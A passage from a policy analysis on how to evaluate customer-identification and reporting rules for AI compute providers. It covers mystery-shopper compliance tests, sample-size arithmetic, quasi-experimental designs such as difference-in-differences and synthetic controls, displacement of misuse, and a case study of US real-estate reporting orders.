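The team repeated the test in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that the share of enquiries leading to an offer without identification rose from 8.7 to 10 percent, while full compliance fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Because the pool of firms had changed, this is only weak evidence that compliance declined, but it gives no support to the view that compliance improved. They also compared countries' laws in 2010 with their firms' answers in the first test. Stricter laws were associated with better compliance but statistically accounted for only about 17 percent of the variation between countries, so reading the rules is a poor substitute for testing firms.

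Banks did little better. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) used shell companies to request accounts and found that banks hardly distinguished between high-risk and low-risk customers.

In a US government test, GAO submitted fictitious applications for subsidised health insurance and tracked whether they led to coverage (*Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, 2025). The federal marketplace approved all four applications for 2024, and 18 of the 20 fictitious applicants for 2025 still had coverage that September. In some of the 2024 cases, the marketplace asked for supporting documents, never received them and provided coverage anyway. A test that ended once documents were requested, as the shell-company experiment did, would have recorded those cases as successes. GAO warns that its results cannot be generalised to all enrollees.

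### Choosing which providers to test

Evaluators first need a list of providers, and the available lists differ widely. Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, tracked 209 firms renting out AI chips and rated 84 of them, claiming coverage of 95 percent of the market by volume. In its commercial directory, *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3*, viabandwidth (2026) lists 588 providers but has verified only 157 as operating their own equipment. The first list would cover most of the computing power, while the second would include more small firms and resellers. Evaluating a rule on cyberattacks would also require lists of ordinary server hosts.

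Evaluators should test every large provider and a random sample of the rest, grouped by size and by whether they resell compute. Each year, they should draw part of the sample from the previous year's firms, to see whether the same firms have improved, and part from a fresh list, to include new firms.

In this hypothetical market, the failure rate is the share of test customers whom providers accept without the required checks. Small firms and resellers can dominate the result if it is unweighted.

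| Type of provider | Number | Share of computing power sold | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 80% | 2% |
| Medium | 45 | 15% | 10% |
| Small firms and resellers | 350 | 5% | 30% |

The average provider fails to comply 27 percent of the time. Weighted by computing power sold, the rate is only 4.6 percent, because most computing comes from firms that rarely fail. The weighted rate is the better measure of how much of the market the rule reaches, and it should be the main figure reported for rules on AI training or chips. Evaluators should count resold computing only at the firm that deals with the final customer, to avoid counting it under both the reseller and its supplier.

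For cyberattacks, the weighted failure rate can understate the risk, because an attacker needs only a few servers and can get them from the type of provider that fails most often. Evaluators should therefore also publish the failure rate for each type of provider.

### How many test purchases are enough

Suppose that evaluators make 60 test purchases and every provider carries out the checks. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 60 independent tests is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

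*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The failure rate could therefore be as high as about 5 percent. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately this upper limit. Evaluators would need 299 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 1 percent. A single failure in 60 tests would raise the limit to about 7.7 percent.

The calculation assumes that each test is independent and that the evaluators chose providers at random. If the 60 purchases consist of three at each of 20 providers, and each provider's software always gives the same answer, there are only 20 independent tests. The limit is then about 14 percent. Adding providers is usually better than repeating tests at the same ones.

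Small samples also make it hard to judge whether providers meet a target such as 90 percent compliance. If a group of providers fails 6 of 60 tests, its measured compliance rate is exactly 90 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 79 to 96 percent. The government should therefore decide beforehand whether a group passes when its measured rate meets the target or only when the whole interval does.

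Some test customers should be clearly lawful and low-risk. They show how often providers turn away people they should accept, and whether staff check risky customers more closely than others.

### Legal authority and safeguards

Findley and colleagues stopped before buying anything partly because signing legal documents in a false name would have been a crime. A test of compute providers that goes as far as opening an account therefore needs a clear legal basis. A statute could authorise an agency to run such tests, or providers could agree to them in writing, perhaps as a condition of a licence or exemption. Tests of foreign resellers may also need permission from the country concerned.

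The government may not have enough staff to do all this itself. Avellar and Grunewald expect the Bureau of Industry and Security to remain short of resources even if it receives the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027. They suggest using accredited private auditors, but no such system exists yet. The regulator should assign the auditors, because an auditor the provider can choose and replace has a reason to be lenient.

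An ethics board approved the shell-company study. The researchers justified the deception by arguing that each reply took firms three to five minutes, that it harmed nobody, that the study served an important purpose and that there was no other way to get honest answers. Findley and colleagues add that research can legitimately hold powerful firms to account. That last argument is weaker for a hosting company with four employees, so evaluators should limit how often they test each small firm.

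Testers should use invented identities. If a provider opens an account for them, they should run nothing harmful on it, pay the bill and close it promptly. Employers should not discipline individual staff over a failed test, because the software or the instructions are often at fault. Data auditors can protect customers' privacy by examining a random sample of records on the provider's premises, with names masked unless a discrepancy requires a closer look.

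EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* sets out a plan that compute regulators could adapt. EBRC, an engineering-biology research consortium, planned to design test orders with advice from DNA providers, law enforcement and security agencies, vary the customers and sequences, and use an anonymised report to brief those concerned. EBRC does not appear to have published results. Consulting providers makes the tests fairer, but providers that know the dates may tighten their checks for a few weeks. Regulators should therefore announce a testing period of, say, two years without giving the dates of the tests.

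### What to publish

Evaluators should publish the number of tests, the failure rate for each type of provider with its margin of error, and the rate of wrongful refusals. They should also divide failures into broad categories:

- The provider asked for no identification.
- It asked for identification but did not insist on it.
- It collected the information but did not verify it.
- It verified the customer but did not file a required report.

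Each category suggests a different remedy. A firm that never asks may not know about the rule, while one that asks but doesn't insist on an answer probably has a problem with its software or sales incentives. The published report should leave out the test profiles and anything else that would help a customer pass a check.

Deciding whether to name firms is harder. Findley and colleagues destroyed all identifying information so that nobody could penalise firms for their answers, but a regulator needs to know which providers failed so that it can make them improve. It could tell each one privately, set a deadline and then test again. Until the deadline passes, it would publish only group results. Naming a provider that still fails would put pressure on it but also show attackers which provider to use, so the regulator should restrict the provider's new accounts before naming it.

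## Estimating the change in misuse

Evaluators can't observe how much misuse there would have been without the rule, so they have to estimate it. The effect of the rule is the difference between that estimate and the misuse they record. They can base the estimate on the same providers before the rule, on providers it doesn't cover, on providers it covers only later, or on a weighted average of other countries. How a government writes and introduces the rule determines which of these is possible.

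### Comparing providers with their own past

A rule that starts on one date for every provider leaves only the past as a comparison. An interrupted time series fits a trend to the months before the rule, extends it, and measures how far misuse departs from it:

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *bt* + *cA*(*t*) + *d*(*t* − *T*)*A*(*t*) + error

Here *Y*(*t*) is misuse in month *t*, the rule starts in month *T*, and *A*(*t*) is 0 before month *T* and 1 from then on. The level and trend before the rule are *a* and *b*, the immediate change in level is *c*, and the change in trend is *d*. The estimated effect *k* months after the start is *c* + *dk*.

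Suppose the number of attacks per month rises by one each month for two years, reaching 100 in the last month before the rule, and is 95 twelve months later. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a fall of 5. The old trend would have reached 112, so a time-series analysis shows a reduction of 17 compared with that trend.

The weakest assumption is that the old trend would have continued. An evaluator who fitted the trend to data up to August 2026 would have missed the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC dated to September, and so would have underestimated the effect of any rule that started in November. Months with high misuse also tend to follow one another, so formulas that treat each month as independent overstate the estimate's precision.

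### Comparing regulated and unregulated providers

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison group to remove trends that affect everyone. With *R* for misuse at regulated providers, *U* for misuse at unregulated ones, and 1 and 2 for before and after:

effect = (*R*₂ − *R*₁) − (*U*₂ − *U*₁)

The comparison assumes that misuse would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule, even if it started at different levels. Compute rules allow several ways to form the groups, and each gives a different reason to doubt this assumption.

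Exempt providers are probably the worst comparison group, although they are the most obvious one. They earn the exemption by running abuse-detection programmes, which would probably have made misuse fall faster on their services than at other providers even without the reporting requirements.

Comparing data centres just above and just below a reporting threshold is more promising. The November 2026 chip rule applies to about 760 or more Nvidia H100 chips, so evaluators could compare data centres that supplied Chinese companies with 800 to 1,000 such chips with those that supplied 500 to 700. Because customers can reduce their contracts to stay below the threshold, evaluators should group the data centres by what they supplied before anyone expected the rule.

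If a rule covers only customers from listed countries, such as China, Chinese companies could be compared with foreign companies from unlisted countries renting in the same data centres, provided that demand from both would have grown at a similar rate without the rule.

All these comparisons also assume that the rule doesn't affect the comparison group, and displacement violates that assumption. In this invented example, the rule is the only thing that changes during the year. It stops 20 cases of misuse a month and moves another 20 to unregulated providers.

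| Providers | Cases before | Cases after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| Unregulated | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | −20 |

Difference-in-differences gives (60 − 100) − (120 − 100) = −60. The method assumes that, without the rule, misuse would have risen by 20 at regulated providers, as it did at unregulated ones. The estimate therefore includes 20 prevented cases that would not have happened even without the rule. Misuse actually fell by 40 at regulated providers and by 20 in total.

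In general, if misuse at regulated providers falls by *F* cases and *M* of those cases move to a comparison group of the same size, the estimated fall is *F* + *M*, but total misuse falls by only *F* − *M*. The estimate is too large by 2*M*, so the rule looks more effective when it displaces more misuse. If all 40 cases had moved, the estimated fall would have been 80, even though the rule prevented no misuse.

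Using an unaffected comparison group would correct the estimate to 40 fewer cases. That covers only regulated providers, so evaluators have to subtract the 20 cases that turned up elsewhere to get the effect on total misuse.

### Finding a comparison group that displaced users won't reach

A good comparison group has to face the same trends as the regulated providers, but the providers most like them are also the ones that attackers will try next. Evaluators therefore need providers that are similar in most respects but hard for displaced attackers to join. For a US identification rule, these might be foreign hosts that accept only customers with a local bank account. Misuse at these hosts should follow the general trend because local criminals use the same attack software as criminals elsewhere. Foreigners turned away by American hosts can't easily sign up.

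Splitting the comparison group helps reveal contamination. Suppose that 50 of the 100 cases at unregulated providers were at hosts open to anyone, where misuse rose to 70, and the other 50 were at closed hosts, where it did not change. Misuse at regulated providers fell by 40 percent. That is a fall of 80 percentage points relative to the open hosts and 40 relative to the closed ones. A gap that large suggests that attackers moved to the open hosts. The displacement quotient, explained in the next section, turns a similar three-way comparison into a measure.

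A Chinese company can't become a Japanese one to avoid the chip rule, although it might rent through a Japanese front. Other foreign customers are still a flawed comparison group, because when data centres are full, any chips that Chinese tenants give up go to someone else. If Chinese companies' rentals fell from 100,000 to 60,000 chips and the comparison group took the other 40,000, difference-in-differences would give an estimated fall of 80,000. Counting requests for capacity instead of signed rentals would reduce this error, since other customers' demand depends less on how many chips are free.

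Contamination can also hide a real effect. If attackers fear that the rule will soon cover unregulated hosts too, misuse may fall in both groups. The method then subtracts the fall among unregulated hosts, called diffusion of benefits, from the rule's estimated effect.

### Rules that start at different times

A government that phases a rule in, perhaps by starting with the largest providers, creates a series of comparisons. Providers still waiting for the rule show what would have happened to those already covered. For providers that start in period *g*, the effect in a later period *t* is:

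effect(*g*, *t*) = [*Y*(*g*, *t*) − *Y*(*g*, *g* − 1)] − [*Y*(waiting, *t*) − *Y*(waiting, *g* − 1)]

The first bracket is the change in misuse at these providers since the period before they started. The second is the change at providers that the rule does not yet cover in period *t*. Evaluators then average the effects over all starting groups and periods.

The older practice was to put every provider into a single regression, which also compares later providers with those already under the rule. This gives wrong estimates when effects grow over time. Suppose large providers start first, and their misuse falls by another 10 cases every quarter as their checks improve. Small providers start a year later, and their misuse also falls by 10 in the first quarter. Comparing them with the large providers makes the rule seem to have no effect on them. The economists Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna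 developed a widely used method that excludes these comparisons.

Displacement is again the most likely problem, because misusers can move to providers that have not yet started reporting. The estimate could also mislead if regulators start with the providers that have the most abuse. Those providers may have just had an unusually bad year, and abuse there may fall with or without the rule. Choosing the order at random would remove that problem but would not prevent displacement.

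The November chip rule is slightly staggered, because data centres already supplying Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The window is short, and these suppliers know the deadline, so they may change their behaviour beforehand.

### Building a comparison from several countries

When a single country adopts a rule, no other country may resemble it closely enough to serve as a comparison. A synthetic control combines several. Evaluators choose weights, usually positive and adding up to 1, so that the weighted mix matches the country's misuse before the rule. The effect in period *t* is:

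effect(*t*) = *Y*(*t*) − [*w*₁*Y*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*Y*₂(*t*) + …]

Suppose country A has 140 attacks a month from its hosts before a rule and 120 afterwards. Over the same period, country B goes from 200 to 220 and country C from 50 to 60. A weighted average of 60 percent B and 40 percent C gives 140 attacks before the rule and 156 afterwards, so the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of 36 attacks a month. In practice, the weighted average should match country A over many months before the rule. Evaluators can then repeat the calculation for countries that adopted no rule. If several of them also show effects of about 36, the result for country A could easily be chance.

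This design would suit a national identification rule, or the licence requirement that the November rule introduced for five named countries. It works badly for a country at the extreme of the market. If more attacks come from American hosts than from any other country's, no weighted average of other countries can match the United States. Displaced attackers also distort the comparison if they move to a country included in the average, and countries with similar hosting markets tend to get both the largest weights and the most displaced attackers.

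### Did a reporting requirement deter anonymous home buyers?

Two groups of economists used the same database to study one US reporting requirement and reached opposite conclusions. When a company buys a home without a mortgage, no lender asks who owns the company. In January 2016 FinCEN ordered title insurers, which protect buyers against defects in ownership, to identify the people behind such companies. From 1 March the orders covered homes above $1 million in Miami-Dade County and above $3 million in Manhattan. FinCEN added 12 counties that summer, and by November 2018 it had lowered the threshold to $300,000 in every covered county. The orders eventually covered 22 counties. They are a fairly close parallel to reporting by compute providers because the purchases stayed lawful and only officials saw the names.

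In *Anonymous Capital Flows and US Housing Markets*, Hundtofte and Rantala (2018) applied a form of interrupted time series to weekly purchases around 1 March 2016. In ProMarket (2018), they estimated that the dollar value of companies' cash purchases fell by 66 percent, or $45 billion a year. When a statistical procedure chose the number of weeks, the estimate was 38 percent smaller than with a year on either side and narrowly missed statistical significance.

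Purchases also fell in counties the orders did not cover. Hundtofte and Rantala attributed this to fear of further regulation. They found no clear evidence that buyers had switched to trusts, cheaper homes or neighbouring counties, though cash purchases by individuals rose somewhat.

In *Anonymous Capital Flows and U.S. Housing Markets*, a discussion of their work, Ozdagli asked why the fall was so large when FinCEN had linked only about 30 percent of the covered purchases to people already named in suspicious-activity reports. Perhaps many lawful buyers had taken out mortgages instead. Ozdagli also wondered why buyers had not rushed to complete purchases between the January announcement and the March start.

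Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi (2022), in *The impact of beneficial ownership transparency on illicit purchases of U.S. property*, used the staggered method, comparing each group of counties with those not yet under an order. They dated each order from its announcement because buyers could react before it took effect. The table converts their estimates from roughly logarithmic units to percentages.

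| | Hundtofte and Rantala | Collin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Zillow property records for 17 states and Washington, DC, ending in 2017 | Zillow property records for counties in 33 states, 2015 to 2019 |
| How they identified companies | A buyer-type code in the records | Words such as "LLC" in the buyer's name |
| Main comparison | The same places before March 2016 | Counties not yet under an order |
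| Change in dollar value | −66% | +1% (95% range: −16% to +20%) |
| Change in number of purchases | – | −4% (95% range: −18% to +12%) |

Part of the gap comes from comparing counties with each other. If fear of regulation reduced purchases everywhere, most of the fall would cancel out in that comparison. Hundtofte and Rantala themselves found little additional effect when later orders started. The new estimates therefore could not have refuted the nationwide fall on their own.

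The stronger explanation is an error in the data. Hundtofte and Rantala identified companies by a two-letter code and dropped every purchase for which the code was blank. Collin and colleagues found that it was blank for 46 percent of company buyers but for less than 1 percent of individuals, and that blanks became much more common from 2016. Hundtofte and Rantala therefore dropped many more company purchases just as the orders began. For example, if companies bought 1,000 homes every month and the share with a blank code rose from 10 to 60 percent, the recorded number would fall from 900 to 400, or by 56 percent, with no change in actual purchases.

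Buyers do not seem to have left the code blank to escape the orders. The code also went missing for sellers, who had no reason to hide from this rule, and the names of the uncoded buyers still showed that they were companies. Collin and colleagues reproduced the earlier graph of the fall, then identified companies by name. This raised the count of company purchases from 2.6 million to about 4.5 million and produced a much smoother series.

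Some doubt remains because Hundtofte and Rantala reported that searching buyers' names for "LLC" gave similar results. If they had searched all the purchases, blank codes could not explain the fall. Collin and colleagues interpreted the report to mean that the search only checked the existing codes. Their account is still more convincing, because they show how the fall arises and what happens when the missing companies are added back to the data.

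In Miami and Manhattan, the number of company cash purchases fell by an estimated 15 percent after the first orders. But purchases by individuals with mortgages, which the orders did not affect, fell by an estimated 35 percent, though with a very wide margin of error. Collin and colleagues then tried a synthetic control. No mix of other counties could match the two markets' luxury sales, so they measured each county relative to its level just before the orders, and again found similar declines in mortgage purchases. They concluded that local shocks had probably caused the fall. Evaluators of compute rules should likewise track an activity that the rule shouldn't change, because a fall in that activity would suggest that something other than the rule is having an effect.

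They also looked for evasion. A 1 percent New York tax on homes sold for $1 million or more produces a cluster of sales just below that price, but they found no such cluster below the reporting thresholds. Purchases through trusts did not rise either. Buyers seem neither to have been deterred nor to have tried to avoid the reports.

#### What the small effect leaves open

A small effect on all company purchases doesn't prove that money launderers kept buying as before. If launderers made 5 percent of those purchases and all stopped buying, the total would fall by only 5 percent, well within the margin of error. Collin and colleagues therefore also examined purchases by newly formed companies and by companies from states that allowed anonymous ownership, where launderers should be more common. They found no overall decline in these groups either.

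They think the orders failed mainly because of weak implementation. Title insurers filed reports on at most 89 percent of covered purchases, FinCEN had examined only one insurer's compliance, and by 2020 officials knew of no property seized because of a report. They also argue that laundering was too common for their method to miss, since 37 percent of the reports named someone whom a bank had previously reported. That argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, banks report many innocent people.

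Even with records of more than 20 million purchases, the study had a margin of error so wide that it could easily have missed a 10 percent fall, the sample target suggested earlier for total misuse. The data included only 18 counties under the orders, and more purchases per county can't make up for having few counties. An evaluation of a rule that covers a handful of large cloud providers would have the same problem.

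A nationwide version of the requirement might have provided a new test, but it was in force for less than three weeks, too short a time to produce much useful data. It took effect on 1 March 2026, and a federal court in Texas struck it down on 19 March, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Issues Updated FAQs Following Vacatur of Residential Real Estate Reporting Rule*.

### Rare and severe misuse

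None of these designs works when the most serious misuse is very rare. Suppose that attackers using rented computing power cause a disaster once every five years on average, and that a rule would halve that rate. If disasters occur independently, the chance of seeing none in *n* years at a rate of *r* a year is e^(−*rn*). The chance of five years without a disaster is therefore 37 percent if the rule does nothing and 61 percent if it works. After five such years, someone who initially thought the two equally likely should raise the probability that the rule works only from 50 to 62 percent.

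Rejecting the old rate at the usual 5 percent level would take 15 years without a disaster. Even if the rule worked, the chance of going that long without one would be only 22 percent.

Evaluators can learn more by reconstructing individual cases. For each severe attack, they establish how the attacker obtained computing power and whether the rule covered that provider. They then ask what would have happened if the provider had followed the rule fully:

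- Would the required checks have flagged the customer?
- Would officials have acted on the report in time?
- Would the attacker have failed to get the computing power elsewhere?

Suppose reviewers put these probabilities at 60, 50 and 40 percent, each assuming the earlier answers are yes. The chance that the rule would have prevented the attack is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12 percent. The last question accounts for displacement, and leaving it out would raise the estimate to 30 percent.

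Warning signs look obvious in hindsight. To guard against this, evaluators can mix the attacker's file, as it stood before the attack, with the files of lawful customers and ask reviewers which customers they would have reported. This also shows how many lawful customers the reviewers would have reported. Two teams should work separately and publish their disagreements.

Counting only successful attacks would make the rule look less effective than it is, because those are the attacks it did not stop. Evaluators should also reconstruct foiled attacks and trace malicious customers whom providers turned away, to see whether the rule was responsible and what the attackers did next. Near misses are more common than disasters, but they are a useful substitute only if the rule affects both in the same way. An identity check that stops careless criminals may greatly reduce near misses without stopping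 a state-backed group.

The same approach suits the chip rule, because few companies train the most powerful models. An evaluator could learn more by finding out where each Chinese laboratory trained its latest model, and what it would have done with more chips, than by running a regression on a dozen companies.

### Policies that start together

*The End of Londongrad* (Collin, Hollenbach and Szakonyi, 2025) found a clearer response to a 2022 British law that required offshore companies owning property to name their real owners in a public register. New purchases by companies registered in tax havens fell relative to purchases by other foreign companies. But Britain passed the law after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when sanctions were also discouraging some of the same buyers. And if some buyers switched from tax-haven companies to companies registered elsewhere, they added purchases to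 the comparison group, so the relative fall overstates how much the law reduced buying.

The November chip rule has even more company. According to Morrison Foerster, the same document rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan of January 2025 for worldwide chip licensing, and tightens the conditions under which factories may handle some firms' chip designs. Two earlier changes in 2026 may also still be affecting rentals, probably in opposite directions:

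- The January rule on licence applications ended the presumption that the United States would refuse to let firms sell China certain chips, such as Nvidia's H200, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. Chinese companies that can buy chips have less need to rent them abroad.
- In May the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that Chinese companies' subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Subsidiaries that can't buy chips have more reason to rent them.

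Evaluators can separate the effects of policies that apply to different groups. The remote-access rule covers Chinese customers in any foreign country, while the new country licences cover chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, whoever rents them. The invented numbers below show how rentals might change at data centres without US headquarters, which aren't exempt from the country licences.

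| Customers | Malaysia | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies | −35% | −20% |
| Other foreign companies | −5% | +10% |

Within each country, the change in rentals is 30 percentage points lower for Chinese companies than for other companies, which is the estimated effect of the remote-access rule. For each kind of customer, the change is 15 points lower in Malaysia than in Japan, which is the estimated effect of the country licence. Both comparisons still assume that other customers have not taken over chips that Chinese companies gave up. If the difference between Chinese and other companies were 30 points in Malaysia and 10 in Japan, either the rules would be changing each other's effects or something else would be affecting one of the groups.

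When two policies apply to the same customers from the same day, no calculation can separate their effects, so evaluators should report a single combined effect. A government that wants to know which policy works has to start them at different times or in different places.

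## Finding out whether misuse stopped or moved

If total misuse falls by 20 cases a month, some attackers may have given up, or most may have moved abroad and become less active there. An estimate of the total effect can't distinguish between these explanations. A government needs to know which is true, because stricter checks at home do nothing about attackers who have already left.

The November 2026 chip rule partly responds to an earlier move of this kind. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, some Chinese companies rented access to chips they could no longer buy. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions that the Chinese company iFlyTek used Nvidia's A100 chips by renting access through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls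 remote access "a path of least resistance" around the controls on physical chips. The renting was not clearly unlawful, but anyone who counted only the chips entering China would have missed it.

### The forms displacement can take

Criminologists usually distinguish six kinds of displacement. Offenders can move to another place, act at another time, choose another target, change their method or switch to another kind of offence. In the sixth kind, new offenders replace those who stop. The table applies these categories to rented computing power.

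| Response | Kind of displacement | Observable sign | Other explanation for the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another provider or country | Place | Groups that investigators already track appear on networks outside the rule | Those networks have grown or cut their prices |
| A reseller | Target | Complaints per server rise for resold servers | One noisy customer draws most of the complaints |
| A false or borrowed identity | Method | Accounts with different owners share devices or means of payment | An agency manages accounts for several clients |
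| Stolen accounts | Target | More lawful customers dispute bills for servers they never started | Password theft has risen everywhere |
| Owned hardware | Kind of offence | Sales of restricted chips rise on the grey market | Demand for AI has grown |
| Smaller jobs | Method | Contracts cluster just below the threshold | Lawful customers want to avoid paperwork |
| Delay | Time | Activity falls when the rule starts and returns months later | The fall was seasonal |
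| New misusers | Offender | Groups with no earlier record carry out the same kinds of attack | Old groups are using new names |

A move can also change how much harm the misuse does. Criminologists call displacement benign if the new offence does less harm than the old one, and malign if it does more. From the US government's point of view, a company makes a benign move if it swaps a rented cluster for a slower one of its own. An example of malign displacement is an attacker leaving an American host for a foreign one that ignores court orders.

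Evaluators should weight displaced cases by harm. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule prevents 20 cases of misuse a month and displaces another 20. If each displaced case does half as much harm as before, the 20 displaced cases do as much harm as 10 of the original ones. If each does twice as much harm, they do as much as all 40 original cases, and the rule has not reduced total harm.

### Split jobs and shell companies

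For AI training, Egan and Heim expect some customers to evade a reporting threshold by splitting a large project into smaller ones, a practice called structuring. They would make providers responsible for recognising when several accounts belong to one customer, which most providers probably do already to enforce their terms of service.

No provider can see what its customers rent from rivals, so Egan and Heim also propose that providers share information. US antitrust law may restrict this. They point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have accepted well-designed sharing of cyber threat information, and they suggest official guidance or a statute to protect providers. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection could limit what the firms reveal, because it lets two firms find the customers on both their lists without showing each other the rest.

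Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, add that governments may need information about customers below the threshold, because the parts of a split job would appear there. They also explain that network records could help, because chips that train a model together exchange a great deal of data. The amount and timing of the traffic leaving a cluster can indicate that machines elsewhere are working on the same job, and the provider can notice this without reading the data.

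Structuring is most likely among customers whose needs only just exceed the threshold, because they can stay under it by splitting a job into two parts. A job 20 times as large would need more than 20 parts, and each additional part makes training slower or harder to manage, which is why developers prefer one large cluster with fast internal connections.

The other evasion Egan and Heim discuss is using shell companies to hide who is renting. In 2023 they hoped the new US register of company owners would help, but FinCEN has since exempted almost every company from it. They also suggested that a government team carry out its own investigations and spot checks, which is practical when few customers rent very large amounts of computing power. Officials could also look for undisclosed resale in criminal markets and reward employees who report violations.

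Spot checks would also give evaluators data if officials chose some of the customers at random. Suppose they investigate 50 randomly chosen new corporate customers and find that five are fronts for someone else. The estimated share of fronts is then 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 22 percent. Investigating only suspicious customers would uncover more fronts, but evaluators couldn't use the results to estimate how common fronts are.

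### Why evaluators should follow actors instead of accounts

On 29 May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Funnull Technology, a company based in the Philippines. According to the Treasury, Funnull bought internet addresses in bulk from major cloud companies and sold them to criminals who ran fake investment websites. American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million. When legitimate providers tried to take a site down, Funnull's service let the criminals switch quickly to new addresses and domain names.

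In a case like this, account records can make the rule look successful while the fraud continues. For example, ten groups of fraudsters might each use 50 addresses a month. If the cloud companies close all 500 and the groups replace them, the companies have recorded 500 closures without stopping anyone. If the seller then moves its business to a host outside the rule, closures at covered providers fall to zero, which looks like deterrence even though all ten groups are still committing fraud.

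Evaluators would have to track both Funnull, to see whether the sanctions disrupted its business, and the fraudsters who bought from it, to see whether they found another supplier. Whether the fraudsters found one matters more to victims, but it is harder to find out because the cloud companies dealt only with Funnull.

Sanctions forbid Americans to deal with the company at all, so the case does not test reporting requirements. But it suggests a weakness in the 2024 proposal, which would have required US providers to ensure that their foreign resellers identified customers. A reseller whose business depends on criminals has little reason to identify its customers honestly.

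### A cohort study of known groups

In a cohort study, evaluators choose a set of groups before the rule starts and follow all of them, wherever they go. For a rule on cyberattacks, the cohort could be attack groups that security firms already track by their malware, servers and working habits. Different firms often give the same group different names, so evaluators should merge the firms' lists before finalizing the cohort.

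Evaluators also need a comparison cohort, because attack groups break up, change suppliers and disappear for many reasons besides the rule. The cohort could be made up of similar groups that rented only from providers the rule doesn't cover. Evaluators should choose both cohorts using the same level of recent activity, since unusually busy groups tend to become less active anyway.

The table defines four outcomes for groups that change their behaviour and a fifth for groups that don't. The numbers are invented, and each cohort has 100 groups.

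| Outcome after a year | Definition | Groups under the rule | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | No activity for six months and separate evidence of an end, such as arrests | 10 | 6 |
| Reduced | Total activity, from all providers and methods, at least a fifth lower | 20 | 14 |
| Moved | Similar total activity, but mostly at other providers or by other methods | 35 | 15 |
| Lost from view | No sightings and no evidence of an end | 25 | 15 |
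| Unchanged | Similar activity at the same providers by the same methods | 10 | 50 |

A group that moves and also becomes less active counts as reduced, with the move recorded separately.

Investigators can't assume that a group they have lost track of was deterred. They recognise groups by their servers, payment details and habits, and a customer identification rule gives attackers a reason to change these. The rule can therefore make more groups disappear from the data even if none of them give up. The most capable groups are probably the best at hiding, so the missing groups may also be more dangerous than those still tracked.

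In the example, 10 percent of the groups under the rule stopped if none of the missing groups did, and 35 percent stopped if all of them did. For the comparison groups, the range is 6 to 21 percent. The rule could therefore have lowered the share of groups that stopped by as much as 11 percentage points or raised it by as much as 29.

Searching for the missing groups in both cohorts can narrow this range. Suppose investigators spend several months doing so. Of the 25 missing groups under the rule, they find 15 active under new names and establish that four have stopped. Of the 15 missing from the comparison cohort, they find eight active and three stopped. The share of groups that stopped is now known to be between 14 and 20 percent under the rule, and between 9 and 13 percent in the comparison cohort. The rule therefore raised that share by between 1 and 11 percentage points, before allowing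 for chance. Evaluators should set aside money for this search at the start and put the same effort into both cohorts.

One group may be responsible for more attacks than 50 others, so evaluators should publish the results both by number of groups and by the share of attacks those groups carried out before the rule took effect.

Following a fixed cohort of misusers can't reveal new ones. If ten groups stop and ten new ones take over their victims, the cohort data will show deterrence even though total misuse stays the same. Evaluators therefore need to measure total misuse as well, to check whether the cohort's behaviour changed the overall amount, and can use the cohort data to explain any change they find.

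### Measuring how much misuse moved

The criminologists Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson published the weighted displacement quotient in 2003 to compare the misuse that moves with the reduction where a measure applies. It uses three groups. *A* is misuse at the providers under the rule, *B* is misuse at a "buffer" of providers where displaced misusers are most likely to go, and *C* is misuse in a control group that the rule doesn't affect. With 1 for before the rule and 2 for after:

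quotient = (*B*₂/*C*₂ − *B*₁/*C*₁) / (*A*₂/*C*₂ − *A*₁/*C*₁)

In the previous section's invented example, misuse fell from 100 to 60 cases a month at regulated providers and rose from 100 to 120 at unregulated ones. If a stable outside area has 200 cases in both periods, the quotient is

(120/200 − 100/200) / (60/200 − 100/200) = 0.1 / −0.2 = −0.5

Half of the reduction in misuse at regulated providers was therefore displaced. A quotient of 0 means none of it was, and −1 means all of it was. Below −1, misuse rose more in the buffer than it fell at the regulated providers. A positive quotient means misuse fell in the buffer too. These readings hold only if misuse fell at the regulated providers relative to the control group, so evaluators should check that first.

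Dividing by the control group removes trends that change every group's count by the same proportion. If AI tools raised all the later counts by half, to 90 at regulated providers, 180 in the buffer and 300 in the control group, the quotient would still be −0.5.

Small counts make the quotient unreliable. If the cases are independent and only chance affects the counts, one month of data on each side of the rule gives a 95 percent range of roughly −1.6 to 0.6, which includes both complete displacement and no displacement. With a year of data on each side at the same monthly levels, the range narrows to about −0.8 to −0.2.

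In burglary studies, the buffer is usually a ring of streets around the protected area. For compute providers, evaluators have to choose the buffer by judging how easily customers could switch to each provider, considering price, means of payment and the time needed to open an account. They could start with the providers where banned customers reappeared before the rule took effect.

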